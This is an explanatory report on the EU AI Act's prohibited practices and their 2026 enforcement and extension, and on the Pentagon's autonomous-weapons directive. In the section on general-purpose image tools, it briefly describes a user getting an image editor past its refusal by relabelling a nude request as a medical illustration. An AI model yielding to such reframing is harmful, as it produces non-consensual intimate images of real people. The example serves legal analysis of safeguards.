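- Predictions about companies are usually allowed, but a sole trader is still a person.
- Predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations, are allowed. A government can't avoid the ban by relabeling a crime, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law.
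- A private company can look for financial irregularities to protect its own business. The ban can apply if it predicts crimes for the police or because a law requires it to.

The Commission's treatment of judges is more debatable. It allows a judge deciding on pretrial detention to consult a risk tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behavior, income and employment. The accused already faces a specific charge, and the judge also considers other evidence. But the tool may rate an unemployed 20-year-old as more dangerous than an employed 50-year-old accused of the same act. Protection for the accused then depends on whether the judge is willing to reject the rating.

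In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice considered automated screening of airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It required a person to review every positive match individually, using objective criteria, to catch false matches and prevent discrimination. The Commission thinks this case law may help define an adequate human assessment under the AI Act.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

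The legislators had two reasons for banning emotion recognition in point (f). They doubted that it works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is inconsistent. They also thought that employees and students are in a weak position to object, which is why the ban is limited to work and education. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk.

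In the ban on emotion recognition, the Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban also protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants. Education includes vocational schools and admission tests. A person can choose to learn a language with an app that infers emotions, but a school can't require its students to use it. Schools may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, as long as the software doesn't also infer emotions such as anxiety.

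The Commission reads the ban more narrowly than its wording by limiting it to systems that use biometric data, meaning data from physical or behavioral characteristics such as the face, voice or way of typing. Point (f) refers to systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data. But the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses such data, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban for consistency. Under this reading, the ban doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood from the words of an email.

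### A worked example: listening for stress in a call center

Suppose a call center buys software that analyzes employees' voices during calls and shows managers a stress score for each employee.

The call center uses an AI system, so it meets the condition on supply or use. It can't defend itself by pointing out that the vendor's terms prohibited this use, because the ban binds users whatever their contract says. The vendor is also liable if it sold the software for this purpose.

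The software relies on biometric data because it analyzes how employees speak. On the Commission's reading, the ban wouldn't apply if the software analyzed only a written transcript, even if the stress score and the managers' use of it were the same. That is odd if the ban aims to protect employees from their employer. It makes more sense if the main worry is that reading emotions from voices and faces is unreliable, although inferences from text can be wrong too.

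The software must also infer an emotion or intention for the ban to apply. The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects only that an employee is tired is allowed. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression. Software can report that an employee raised their voice, but not infer from this that they are angry.

The Act's examples of emotions don't include stress, which has both a physical and an emotional side. The Commission nevertheless treats general monitoring of stress levels at work as prohibited, and says employers may not use stress measurements to gauge anxiety. Renaming the score "vocal fatigue" would help the vendor only if the software measured tiredness. An authority would probably look at what the developers trained the software to detect and what managers learn from the dashboard.

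The call center is plainly a workplace, even for employees who take calls at home. The company may, however, analyze customers' voices for anger or impatience, for example to help employees handle difficult calls. It would need to separate the customer's voice from the employee's on each recording, or at least make sure that any incidental analysis of employees did not affect them.

The Commission limits the medical exception to therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, which excludes general monitoring of well-being, even to detect burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing fraud. An employer may measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as among people who operate dangerous machines, but may not reuse the data to judge their performance. An ordinary call center has no such danger, but an emergency dispatch center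 might, because an overwhelmed dispatcher could make a fatal mistake. The dispatch center would still have to show that less intrusive measures, such as shorter shifts, wouldn't be enough.

The stress scores are therefore illegal. Under the Commission's reading, the company could keep a version of the software for training if only the employee saw the results and they had no effect on the employment relationship, although the text of point (f) has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

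### Police use of live facial recognition

Point (h) prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification, which usually means comparing the faces of passers-by with a database. The ban also covers systems that work with a short delay, but not a significant one. The Commission considers the delay significant by the time the person has probably left the place. Police can therefore search recorded footage afterwards, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

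Live identification is allowed where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. searching for missing people or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years in prison.

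Even then, police can use it only if their country has a law permitting it. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database (afterwards, in urgent cases) and get prior authorization. They must also limit the search to particular people, a defined area and a set period.

These conditions bar police from scanning a crowd for anyone on a general watchlist. For example, police may not use live facial recognition at the entrances to a festival in the hope of catching wanted criminals, but they may be able to use it if they have a photograph of a particular drug trafficker and reason to think he will attend. They can't use it to catch a burglar, however precise the description or small the search area, because burglary isn't on the list of serious crimes.

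Whether the ban applies also depends on whom the system is run for. A shopping mall that uses live facial recognition to find shoplifters for its own purposes is outside the ban, but the ban applies if the police entrust the mall with the task. Data protection law may still stop the mall from using the system for itself, as it stopped a Dutch supermarket.

A use of AI can fall outside Article 5's bans and still violate human rights law. In one of the Commission's examples of a permitted use, police try to identify the organizer of an unregistered protest by comparing recorded camera footage with photographs from social media. Article 5 allows this because the identification isn't live. But the example is based on *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found such use of facial recognition disproportionate.

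### The exclusion for defense and national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the whole Act if they are supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who uses the system, so it covers both an intelligence service that uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence and a private company that does so on its behalf. Police must follow Article 5 even when they use the same software to try to prevent a terrorist attack, because the Act treats protecting public security as law enforcement.

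A company that sells one system for both intelligence work and policing has to comply with the Act as a provider, but the intelligence service can still use that system for national security without following the Act. A military system comes under the Act as soon as someone uses it for law enforcement or a humanitarian mission, even temporarily.

Governments have an incentive to describe policing as national security, but the Court of Justice has limited their ability to do so in other areas of law. It defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing terrorism but not, for example, road safety. It has also held that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. These judgments should help courts decide whether a use falls under Article 2(3), but the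 AI Act's bans still don't apply to uses that do.

The American framework of 2024 had almost the opposite scope to the EU's ban, which has never covered European intelligence agencies. The framework applied only to national security systems, and it barred American intelligence agencies from inferring people's emotions without a justified reason.

### Providers whose customers misuse a general-purpose system

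Article 5 doesn't mention general-purpose AI, but the Commission applies it to any AI system, including a chatbot that can serve many purposes. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls this an extension of the bans, which may be too strong because the text covers "an AI system" without exempting general-purpose ones. The think tank also notes that the Commission's guidelines address finished systems and not the underlying models.

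A provider may not supply a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be directly used in a prohibited way. The provider's duties depend on the ban. A chatbot can itself manipulate people, so under the ban on manipulation the Commission expects the provider to build in safeguards and be able to demonstrate that they work. Under bans that depend on what the customer is doing, such as those on emotion recognition or crime prediction, it mainly expects the provider to set clear terms and instructions and respond to known misuse.

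Suppose a company asks a general-purpose assistant to listen to recorded job interviews and rank the applicants by how nervous they sound. The company violates point (f), even if it had to bypass a safeguard and nobody could have foreseen the misuse. The provider has a reasonable defense if it prohibited such uses and had no sign of this misuse. Its defense is much weaker if it advertised the assistant for assessing applicants' confidence, or ignored a report about what the company was doing. Releasing the system under an open-source license wouldn't help the provider, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

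The rules are less clear for systems that an organization builds for itself. The Commission counts "in-house development and deployment" as putting a system into service, which the bans cover. But the Act exempts research and development before a system enters service, and the Future of Privacy Forum sees an inconsistency between the two. The most natural way to reconcile them is to apply the bans from the point when the organization first uses the system for real work or tests it on people in real conditions.

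### Whether the thresholds are too high

The academic paper *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) criticizes Article 5 for its limited scope. The conditions described above partly support this criticism. A manipulative system is legal unless it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and a crime prediction system may be legal if it uses one substantial fact besides the profile. Each condition also gives a company another way to contest a case.

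The Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines. It also points out that many systems outside the bans are still regulated as high-risk, and that data protection, consumer and discrimination law continue to apply. A French court, for instance, used data protection rules to stop two schools from testing facial recognition at their gates.

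This is a good argument against banning every questionable use outright, but it is less convincing for harms that the other laws don't address well. For example, a companion app that makes thousands of people slightly more isolated might not cause significant harm to any one of them, and they may have freely consented to its use of their data. The Commission considers scale and cumulative effects when it assesses harm, but says the effects on individuals must always be significant.

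The Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace broadly. It gives "emotions" and "workplace" a wide meaning and interprets the medical and safety exceptions strictly, citing the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. Companies therefore can't assume that the Commission will interpret unclear cases in their favour.

How the bans interact with data protection law is also unsettled. The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails if an automated decision qualifies for an exception under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but involves a practice that Article 5 bans. A company probably has to comply with both, because permission under one law doesn't normally cancel a prohibition in another. But the AI Act states that it "shall not affect" the data protection rules, which gives companies room to argue otherwise.

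National courts can refer such questions to the Court of Justice. Emotion recognition would make a good test case, because the Commission has departed from the wording of point (f) by limiting the ban to biometric data and by allowing private training. If the Court followed the wording more closely, software that infers employees' moods from their emails could be banned, and so could the training version of the call center's software.

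## How the EU bans are enforced and how they were extended in 2026

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act took effect in February 2025, but the authorities responsible for investigating breaches did not get their powers under the Act until August 2026. The Court of Justice can interpret Article 5 only if somebody brings a case, and for those 18 months no regulator could use the Act's own procedure to start one. By August 2026, the EU's legislature had added two more bans.

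### Who enforces Article 5

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and a country can divide it among several of them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an Irish bill of February 2026 that assigns emotion recognition at work to the Workplace Relations Commission, financial services to the Central Bank, and certain practices on online platforms to the media regulator. The bill assigns other prohibitions to the Data Protection Commission and has a new AI Office of Ireland coordinate the authorities.

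Each regulator knows its own field, but a company that sells the same system to banks and employers may have to deal with two regulators. Approaches can also differ between countries. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that researchers therefore expect uneven enforcement.

The European Commission's AI Office handles some of the largest companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gave it sole charge of two groups of AI systems:

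- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as EU law defines them.

The exceptions include critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that police, border agencies or financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises only the supplier, so if an employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants by how nervous they sound, the office can investigate OpenAI, but a national authority has to deal with the employer. An authority that suspects a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

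The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the bans against the EU's own institutions and agencies. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for a breach of Article 5, according to the law firm CMS.

### August 2025 or August 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement of the bans from August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list, gives the start date as August 2, 2026.

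Article 113 of the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, explains the disagreement. The chapters on governance and penalties applied from August 2025, so by then countries should have named their authorities and set their fines. The chapter on market surveillance applies only from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. It contains the right to complain and the procedure for investigating a system and ordering it off the market. The Omnibus changed other dates in Article 113 but not these.

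The Commission's date is therefore the one that matters in practice. For a year the Act had fines for breaking the bans but no working procedure for investigating a breach. People could still try to rely on the bans in a national court, because the bans already applied.

Many countries were also late in naming their authorities. The deadline was August 2, 2025, but Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. Some countries may have chosen an authority without appearing on the list. But the Commission's May 2026 review also described the authorities as still "in the process of being designated", and Ireland's AI Office opened only that summer.

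### From complaint to fine

The steps below apply the procedure on the European Commission's page *Article 79* to the call center whose software scores employees' voices for stress.

1. An employee complains to the national authority. Anyone may complain. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the employee no right to a ruling.
2. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the software complies with the Act. The call center and the vendor must cooperate.
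3. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. The deadline can be at most 15 working days.
4. If the breach extends beyond the country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
5. If the company doesn't comply, the authority bans or restricts the software on its national market.
6. The Commission and the other countries have 30 days to object, compared with three months for breaches of other parts of the Act. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate steps in their own markets.

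The authority can also impose a fine. For large companies, the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €700,000. That is reasonable for a small company that misjudged the rules, but it may not deter one whose whole business is a banned product.

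When setting a fine, the authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional, and whether the company cooperated or reported itself. Each country decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a city that runs an illegal social scoring scheme might have to stop but not pay a fine.

The AI Office can impose the same maximum fines. To investigate, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and order a company to explain its AI system. Before finding a breach, the office must give the company its preliminary findings. It can close a case by making the company's promises legally binding, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies it.

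### The cases so far

In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. In its May review, the Commission also noted a lack of practical experience with the bans. Some websites describe Article 5 fines from the first months of 2026, but they conflict with both sources and with the dates in Article 113.

It is harder to tell what has happened since August. The AI Office must publish any decision that finds a breach or accepts binding promises, but it doesn't have to announce that it has opened an investigation. National authorities report their fines to the Commission once a year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" when it supervises general-purpose models. If it handles banned practices the same way, the public may see little of its early work.

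### Scraped faces and data protection law

Regulators had already acted against some of the banned practices under data protection law. The best-known case involves Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and charges police to search them. Point (e) of Article 5 now bans this kind of untargeted scraping.

The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that the company had no legal basis for processing people's biometric data and had not properly informed those people. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the original order. The company says EU data protection law doesn't apply to it, since it has no offices or customers in the EU.

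An authority would probably find a breach of Article 5 easier to prove than a breach of data protection law, because it wouldn't have to examine the company's legal basis for using the data. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is also higher than the 4% of turnover that data protection law allows.

But the AI Act may not cover a scraper that stays out of the European market. It generally applies only when someone supplies or uses the system in the EU, or uses its output there. Data protection law can apply to a foreign company that monitors the behavior of people in the EU, even if it sells nothing there. Data protection law may therefore still work better against a company like Clearview, although collecting a fine from a company with no European assets is hard under either law.

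European customers are easier to reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's own police in 2021 for using Clearview.

### Why legislators added two bans

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its obligations. The proposal included no changes to Article 5.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. "Nudification" apps, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked, were already widespread. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the new bans came at a time when the Commission, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and two British regulators opened formal investigations over AI-generated images of this kind.

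Existing law covered parts of the problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which supports the ban, notes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, deals mainly with how such images spread. Criminal law can punish the person who makes an image, and the AI Act could add a rule for the companies that supply the tools.

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26 and had reached a provisional deal with the member states' governments by May 8, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The final regulation is dated July 8, and the new bans have applied since December 2, 2026.

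### What the new bans cover

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It has an exception for people who have a legal defense under national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards. A company that tests its model in several countries may therefore need to check the rules in each.

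The recitals, which explain the legislators' intentions, place several things outside the ban on intimate material:

- nude images that don't depict an identifiable person
- cartoonish or physically impossible bodies
- partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity
- edits to an existing intimate image that don't expose more of the person, such as a change of background
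- medical uses, including emergencies in which a patient can't consent.

Point (ba) leaves an important gap because it excludes partly nude pictures. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a system that produces only such pictures of adults falls outside point (ba), however humiliating they are for the women. Legislators had a reason to exclude these pictures, since a clothing shop's virtual fitting room may also show customers in swimwear, but a consent requirement could have distinguished fitting rooms from systems that make such pictures without the person's consent.

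### What they require of general-purpose image tools

Someone who uses an AI system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of generating prohibited material, so a company that generates such material by accident does not break it. The Act also excludes purely personal, non-professional use, so it probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. In such a case, prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law.

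Suppliers can violate the bans in two ways. The first is to supply a system intended to make the prohibited material. The second is to supply an ordinary image tool without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent such material and correct misuse, when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification.

Suppose a company offers a general image editor. A user uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a nude version. The editor refuses, but it produces the image when the user calls the request a medical illustration. If this worked once and nobody can repeat it, the outcome is hardly reproducible. But if the trick works on most photographs and users are sharing it online, the company has to respond or risk breaching the ban.

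The recitals mention possible safeguards, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company can therefore comply even if its filter sometimes fails, but it has to keep up as better methods appear. A service built for making intimate images must also have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.

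This goes further than the original bans because the statute itself makes the quality of the safeguards part of the ban. The original bans do not list safeguards, so the Commission had to work out from a general prohibition what a chatbot provider should do about manipulation.

The rule is harder to apply to models that anyone can download and change. The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code that switches on a filter is probably not significant, but retraining the model on thousands of explicit images probably is. Anyone who retrains a model for this purpose and offers it to others in the EU is likely to become a supplier of a banned system. The original developer's duty to correct misuse is lighter in this case, because the recitals take account of how a company distributes its system, including open-source releases.

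### Objections and the first days

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but calls the new bans rushed. It argues that legislators should have waited for the annual review that Article 112 of the Act requires. But that review can only recommend a change, and the Commission finished it on May 20, after negotiators had reached their deal. Waiting would have meant starting a separate legislative procedure. Still, more consultation might have exposed the gap for partly nude images or produced a definition of significant modification.

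EDRi also objects that companies can still export AI systems that are banned inside the EU. This problem affects all of Article 5, which protects the European market and the people in it. A European developer that sells a social scoring system only to foreign governments may not be breaching the ban, and the new entries don't change that.

Enforcement is the more immediate problem. Research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on December 2. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban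 to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

A count on the day the ban began can't show whether the authorities are failing, since even a quick case would take weeks. But nearly all the operators ignored the date, which they had known since July. National authorities are probably responsible for many such sites, because the AI Office doesn't oversee small companies that build apps on somebody else's model. The AI Office does oversee Grok, which is part of a very large platform. A fine may achieve little if a site's owner is anonymous or abroad. In that case, EU product safety law allows authorities to have internet companies restrict access to the site, as a last resort against a serious risk.

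The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. It can send such requests under the Digital Services Act, so they aren't necessarily Article 5 cases. They may still be a faster way to reduce the number of users, because the small operators of these tools get customers through app stores and advertising.

### The Commission's first annual review

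The Commission must assess every year whether the list of bans needs to change. For its first review, it required that a practice be seriously harmful, missing from Article 5, and not fully covered by other EU law.

The review found one such gap, for AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover them, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behavior. The Commission recommended no other additions.

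The Commission had consulted the member states, most of which saw no need for a change, and had received 547 responses to a public consultation. Slightly more than 10% of the respondents proposed new bans. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. About a fifth of them involved practices that Article 5 covered or that were similar enough to examine further. The database relies mostly on press reports, and its summaries were often too short for the Commission to tell whether a ban applied.

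The Commission marked several practices for further monitoring:

- emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration
- manipulative and addictive design
- AI companions and mental health chatbots
- scams, where the ban on manipulation requires significant financial harm
- AI systems meant to create malware that could damage critical infrastructure.

The Commission's caution is understandable for practices that other laws already cover, such as fraud. Its reasoning on migration is weaker. It saw no immediate need for a ban because it lacked evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people. But those rules had not yet begun to apply, and the Omnibus has since postponed them until December 2027 for most uses of emotion recognition, so evidence that they fail can't exist before then. A database of press reports is also likely to miss harm to asylum seekers, who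 may not know that a system has analyzed their emotions and have good reason not to complain about the authority deciding their case.

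## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act excludes systems that armed forces use only for military purposes, so its bans don't cover weapons. In the United States, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

The current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), forbids no class of weapon, not even weapons that find and kill people without an operator's approval. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows certain weapons only if senior officials approve them before formal development and again before fielding.

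### What counts as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

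On its own, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to keep control of the decision about what to attack.

A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. If an operator tells a weapon to attack any T-72 in a valley, the operator has chosen a type of target and the weapon selects the individual tanks, so the weapon is autonomous.

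The definitions overlap, because a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets but semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to attack only what an operator selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The Altius therefore seems to fit both definitions. Whether a weapon needs review depends on its intended use, since the rules exempt a semi-autonomous weapon unless it has a mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. The military can avoid a review by deciding not to use a capability that the weapon already has.

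### Who approves a weapon

Three officials must each approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must all approve the weapon before the military fields it.

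The first review deals with designs and plans. Officials must verify that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or get further input from an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that there are plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

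By the second review, developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The officials also check operator training, the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service and the final legal review.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's goals, and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. A commander defending a city from missiles would probably accept a higher risk than one attacking a warehouse, so a single number for all weapons would make little sense. But without any number, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers are strict.

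Formal development also starts fairly late. In all but the largest programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. The military can therefore do early research on an autonomous weapon without the officials' approval, but it can't use a prototype in actual operations, because that counts as fielding.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially" enough to go beyond the original approval. This rule could be hard to apply to AI software that developers update every few weeks, because many small updates may add up to a substantial change.

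### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against "time-critical or saturation attacks"
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

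Except for the one covering semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. All exempt weapons must still go through the usual procurement, testing and legal checks.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed vehicles because it doesn't require the incoming attack to be fast or large. It will cover more weapons as the military buys more drones.

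The directive excludes some weapons, including cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. Mines can kill without anyone choosing the victim, but separate policies and treaties cover them.

The directive doesn't specify who decides whether a weapon is exempt. Procurement rules must require someone to document the decision, and program staff can ask a Pentagon working group for advice, but they don't have to. As a result, a weapon that staff misclassify could escape scrutiny, as a misclassified use could under the 2024 framework.

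In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The general requirements for design and testing still apply, as does the law of war. A waiver makes sense because troops facing a new kind of drone attack may not survive a long approval process. But the directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards, so a weapon that enters service through a waiver could stay in service after the emergency ends.

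### Three weapons under the rules

**A ship's missile defense gun** is an autonomous weapon because, once a sailor switches on the automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires without further input. It works this way because the crew may have only seconds to react. The sailor can stop the gun, so it is operator-supervised. Its targets are missiles, which are materiel, and it protects a crewed ship from a time-critical attack. It needs no senior review, chiefly because it is used for defense.

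**A munition that searches for radars.** The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects a radar and then destroys it. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A similar munition developed by the US military would need both reviews. It would select the targets itself, because its operator would choose only the search area and the type of radar. The operator could argue that this amounts to selecting the targets, but a target group has to be "specific", and a type of radar isn't. The exemptions for defense wouldn't apply, even if an operator could call the munition off, because it wouldn't be intercepting an attack.

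If an operator marks a truck on a screen and a drone follows and hits it, the directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous because the operator "selected" the truck. This holds even if jamming cuts the radio link. A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself and time the impact, so the drone needs no senior review.

Fairly small changes would reverse these results:

| Weapon | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
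| Ship's gun | It fires automatically at launchers on shore that aren't attacking the ship | Needs review, because it isn't intercepting an attack |
| Ship's gun | It automatically targets people trying to board | Needs review, because people aren't materiel |
| Radar-hunting munition | It has no general search mode, the operator picks one radar battery, and launch procedures keep other radars out of the sensor's view | No review, because the operator selected a specific group |
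| Pursuit drone | It looks for another truck if it loses the first | Needs review, because the drone selects the second truck |

Groups of targets are harder to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them individually.

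Whether the drones count as autonomous may depend on whether they can recognize the original tanks. The operator selected those tanks, and they arguably remain selected after the formation breaks up. But if the drones can identify only the model of tank, they might attack one that was never in the formation. They would then be attacking a type of target, which makes them autonomous.

### The phrase "human in the loop"

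The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", though people often attribute it to the directive. The phrase usually means that a person must approve each attack. A "human on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised weapons.

The directive allows both kinds, as well as autonomous weapons that nobody can call back after launch. Its general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can exercise that judgment before the attack by deciding when and where to use the weapon and what limits to set. US diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

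Some of the confusion comes from using "loop" more broadly. If it includes the decision to launch, almost every weapon has a human in the loop, including the radar-hunting munition. Two people could therefore agree that humans must stay in the loop but disagree about whether someone has to approve each target.

Requiring human approval for every shot can be impractical. The crew of a ship under missile attack may not have enough time to give it, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. These reasons are much weaker for a slow attack on people in a town, where an operator has time to look and a mistake could kill civilians. The word "appropriate" lets reviewers treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't require them to insist on a human decision in either.

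A legislator or AI company that wants a person to approve every strike has to write that rule separately. A promise to comply with Directive 3000.09 would still permit a weapon that selects its own targets if the Pentagon had approved it.

### Software that picks targets for people to approve

Suppose a program combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages to produce a ranked list of targets. An officer approves each target, and an artillery unit fires. The directive doesn't apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", so it can cover this program only if the program counts as one.

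The Pentagon's military dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed to operate them. The program could qualify as related equipment. But it may serve dozens of units with different weapons, and its developers could argue that it is an intelligence tool and that the artillery is the weapon.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande point out that the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, yet people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile that delivers the force. If software assigns the targets and decides when to strike, the important decision takes place in the software. Bondar and Mande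 would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

This would close a gap. A future program might choose a target and order the nearest drone to attack it. Because the drone would strike only the target it received, someone who looked at the drone alone might call it semi-autonomous. The program might then never get a senior review, even though no human selected the target.

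The proposal makes less difference to the program in the example, because an officer still approves each target. The 2023 text allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and prioritize targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision, so the program would be exempt from the senior reviews even if it counted as part of a weapon system. In that case, it would still have to meet the directive's other standards, such as realistic testing, a clear interface and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. If it isn't part of a weapon system, none of these standards apply.

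Bondar and Mande also say their change would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". This is much broader than their proposed definition, and could include a program that only identifies vehicles in photographs. Senior Pentagon officials would need a lot of time to review every such program, and might give less attention to the most dangerous ones. A better rule might apply the testing standards to all targeting software and require senior review only for software that can order an attack by itself.

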